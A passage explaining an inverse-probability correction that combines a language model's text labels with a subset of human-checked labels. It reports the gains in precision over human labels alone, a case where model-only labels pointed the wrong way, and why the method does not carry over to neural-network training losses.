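if a person checked it, where π was its chance of being checked, and just the model's label if nobody did. Suppose the model labels an article 1 for "left-leaning", a person labels it 0, and π was 0.1. The article then counts as 1 − 1/0.1 = −9, because it also stands in for nine similar articles that nobody checked. With enough texts, the average comes out right even if the model's labels are biased.

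With 500 human labels, this gave estimates as precise as those from about 650 to 2,100 human labels alone, depending on the question. Choosing the texts for human review at random worked less well on all five questions, and on two of them it was worse than using the human labels alone. On one question about news coverage of global warming, using only the model's labels gave an effect in the wrong direction, and the 90% confidence intervals never contained the true value.

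The same correction could in principle apply to a student's training loss, so that a few human labels offset the errors in many model labels. However, the theory covers only convex losses, such as those of linear and logistic regression, not those of neural networks. A single checked example with a small π would also have a very large influence on training. A developer building a training set can still use the sampling rule and have people check mostly uncertain labels, plus a few confident ones.
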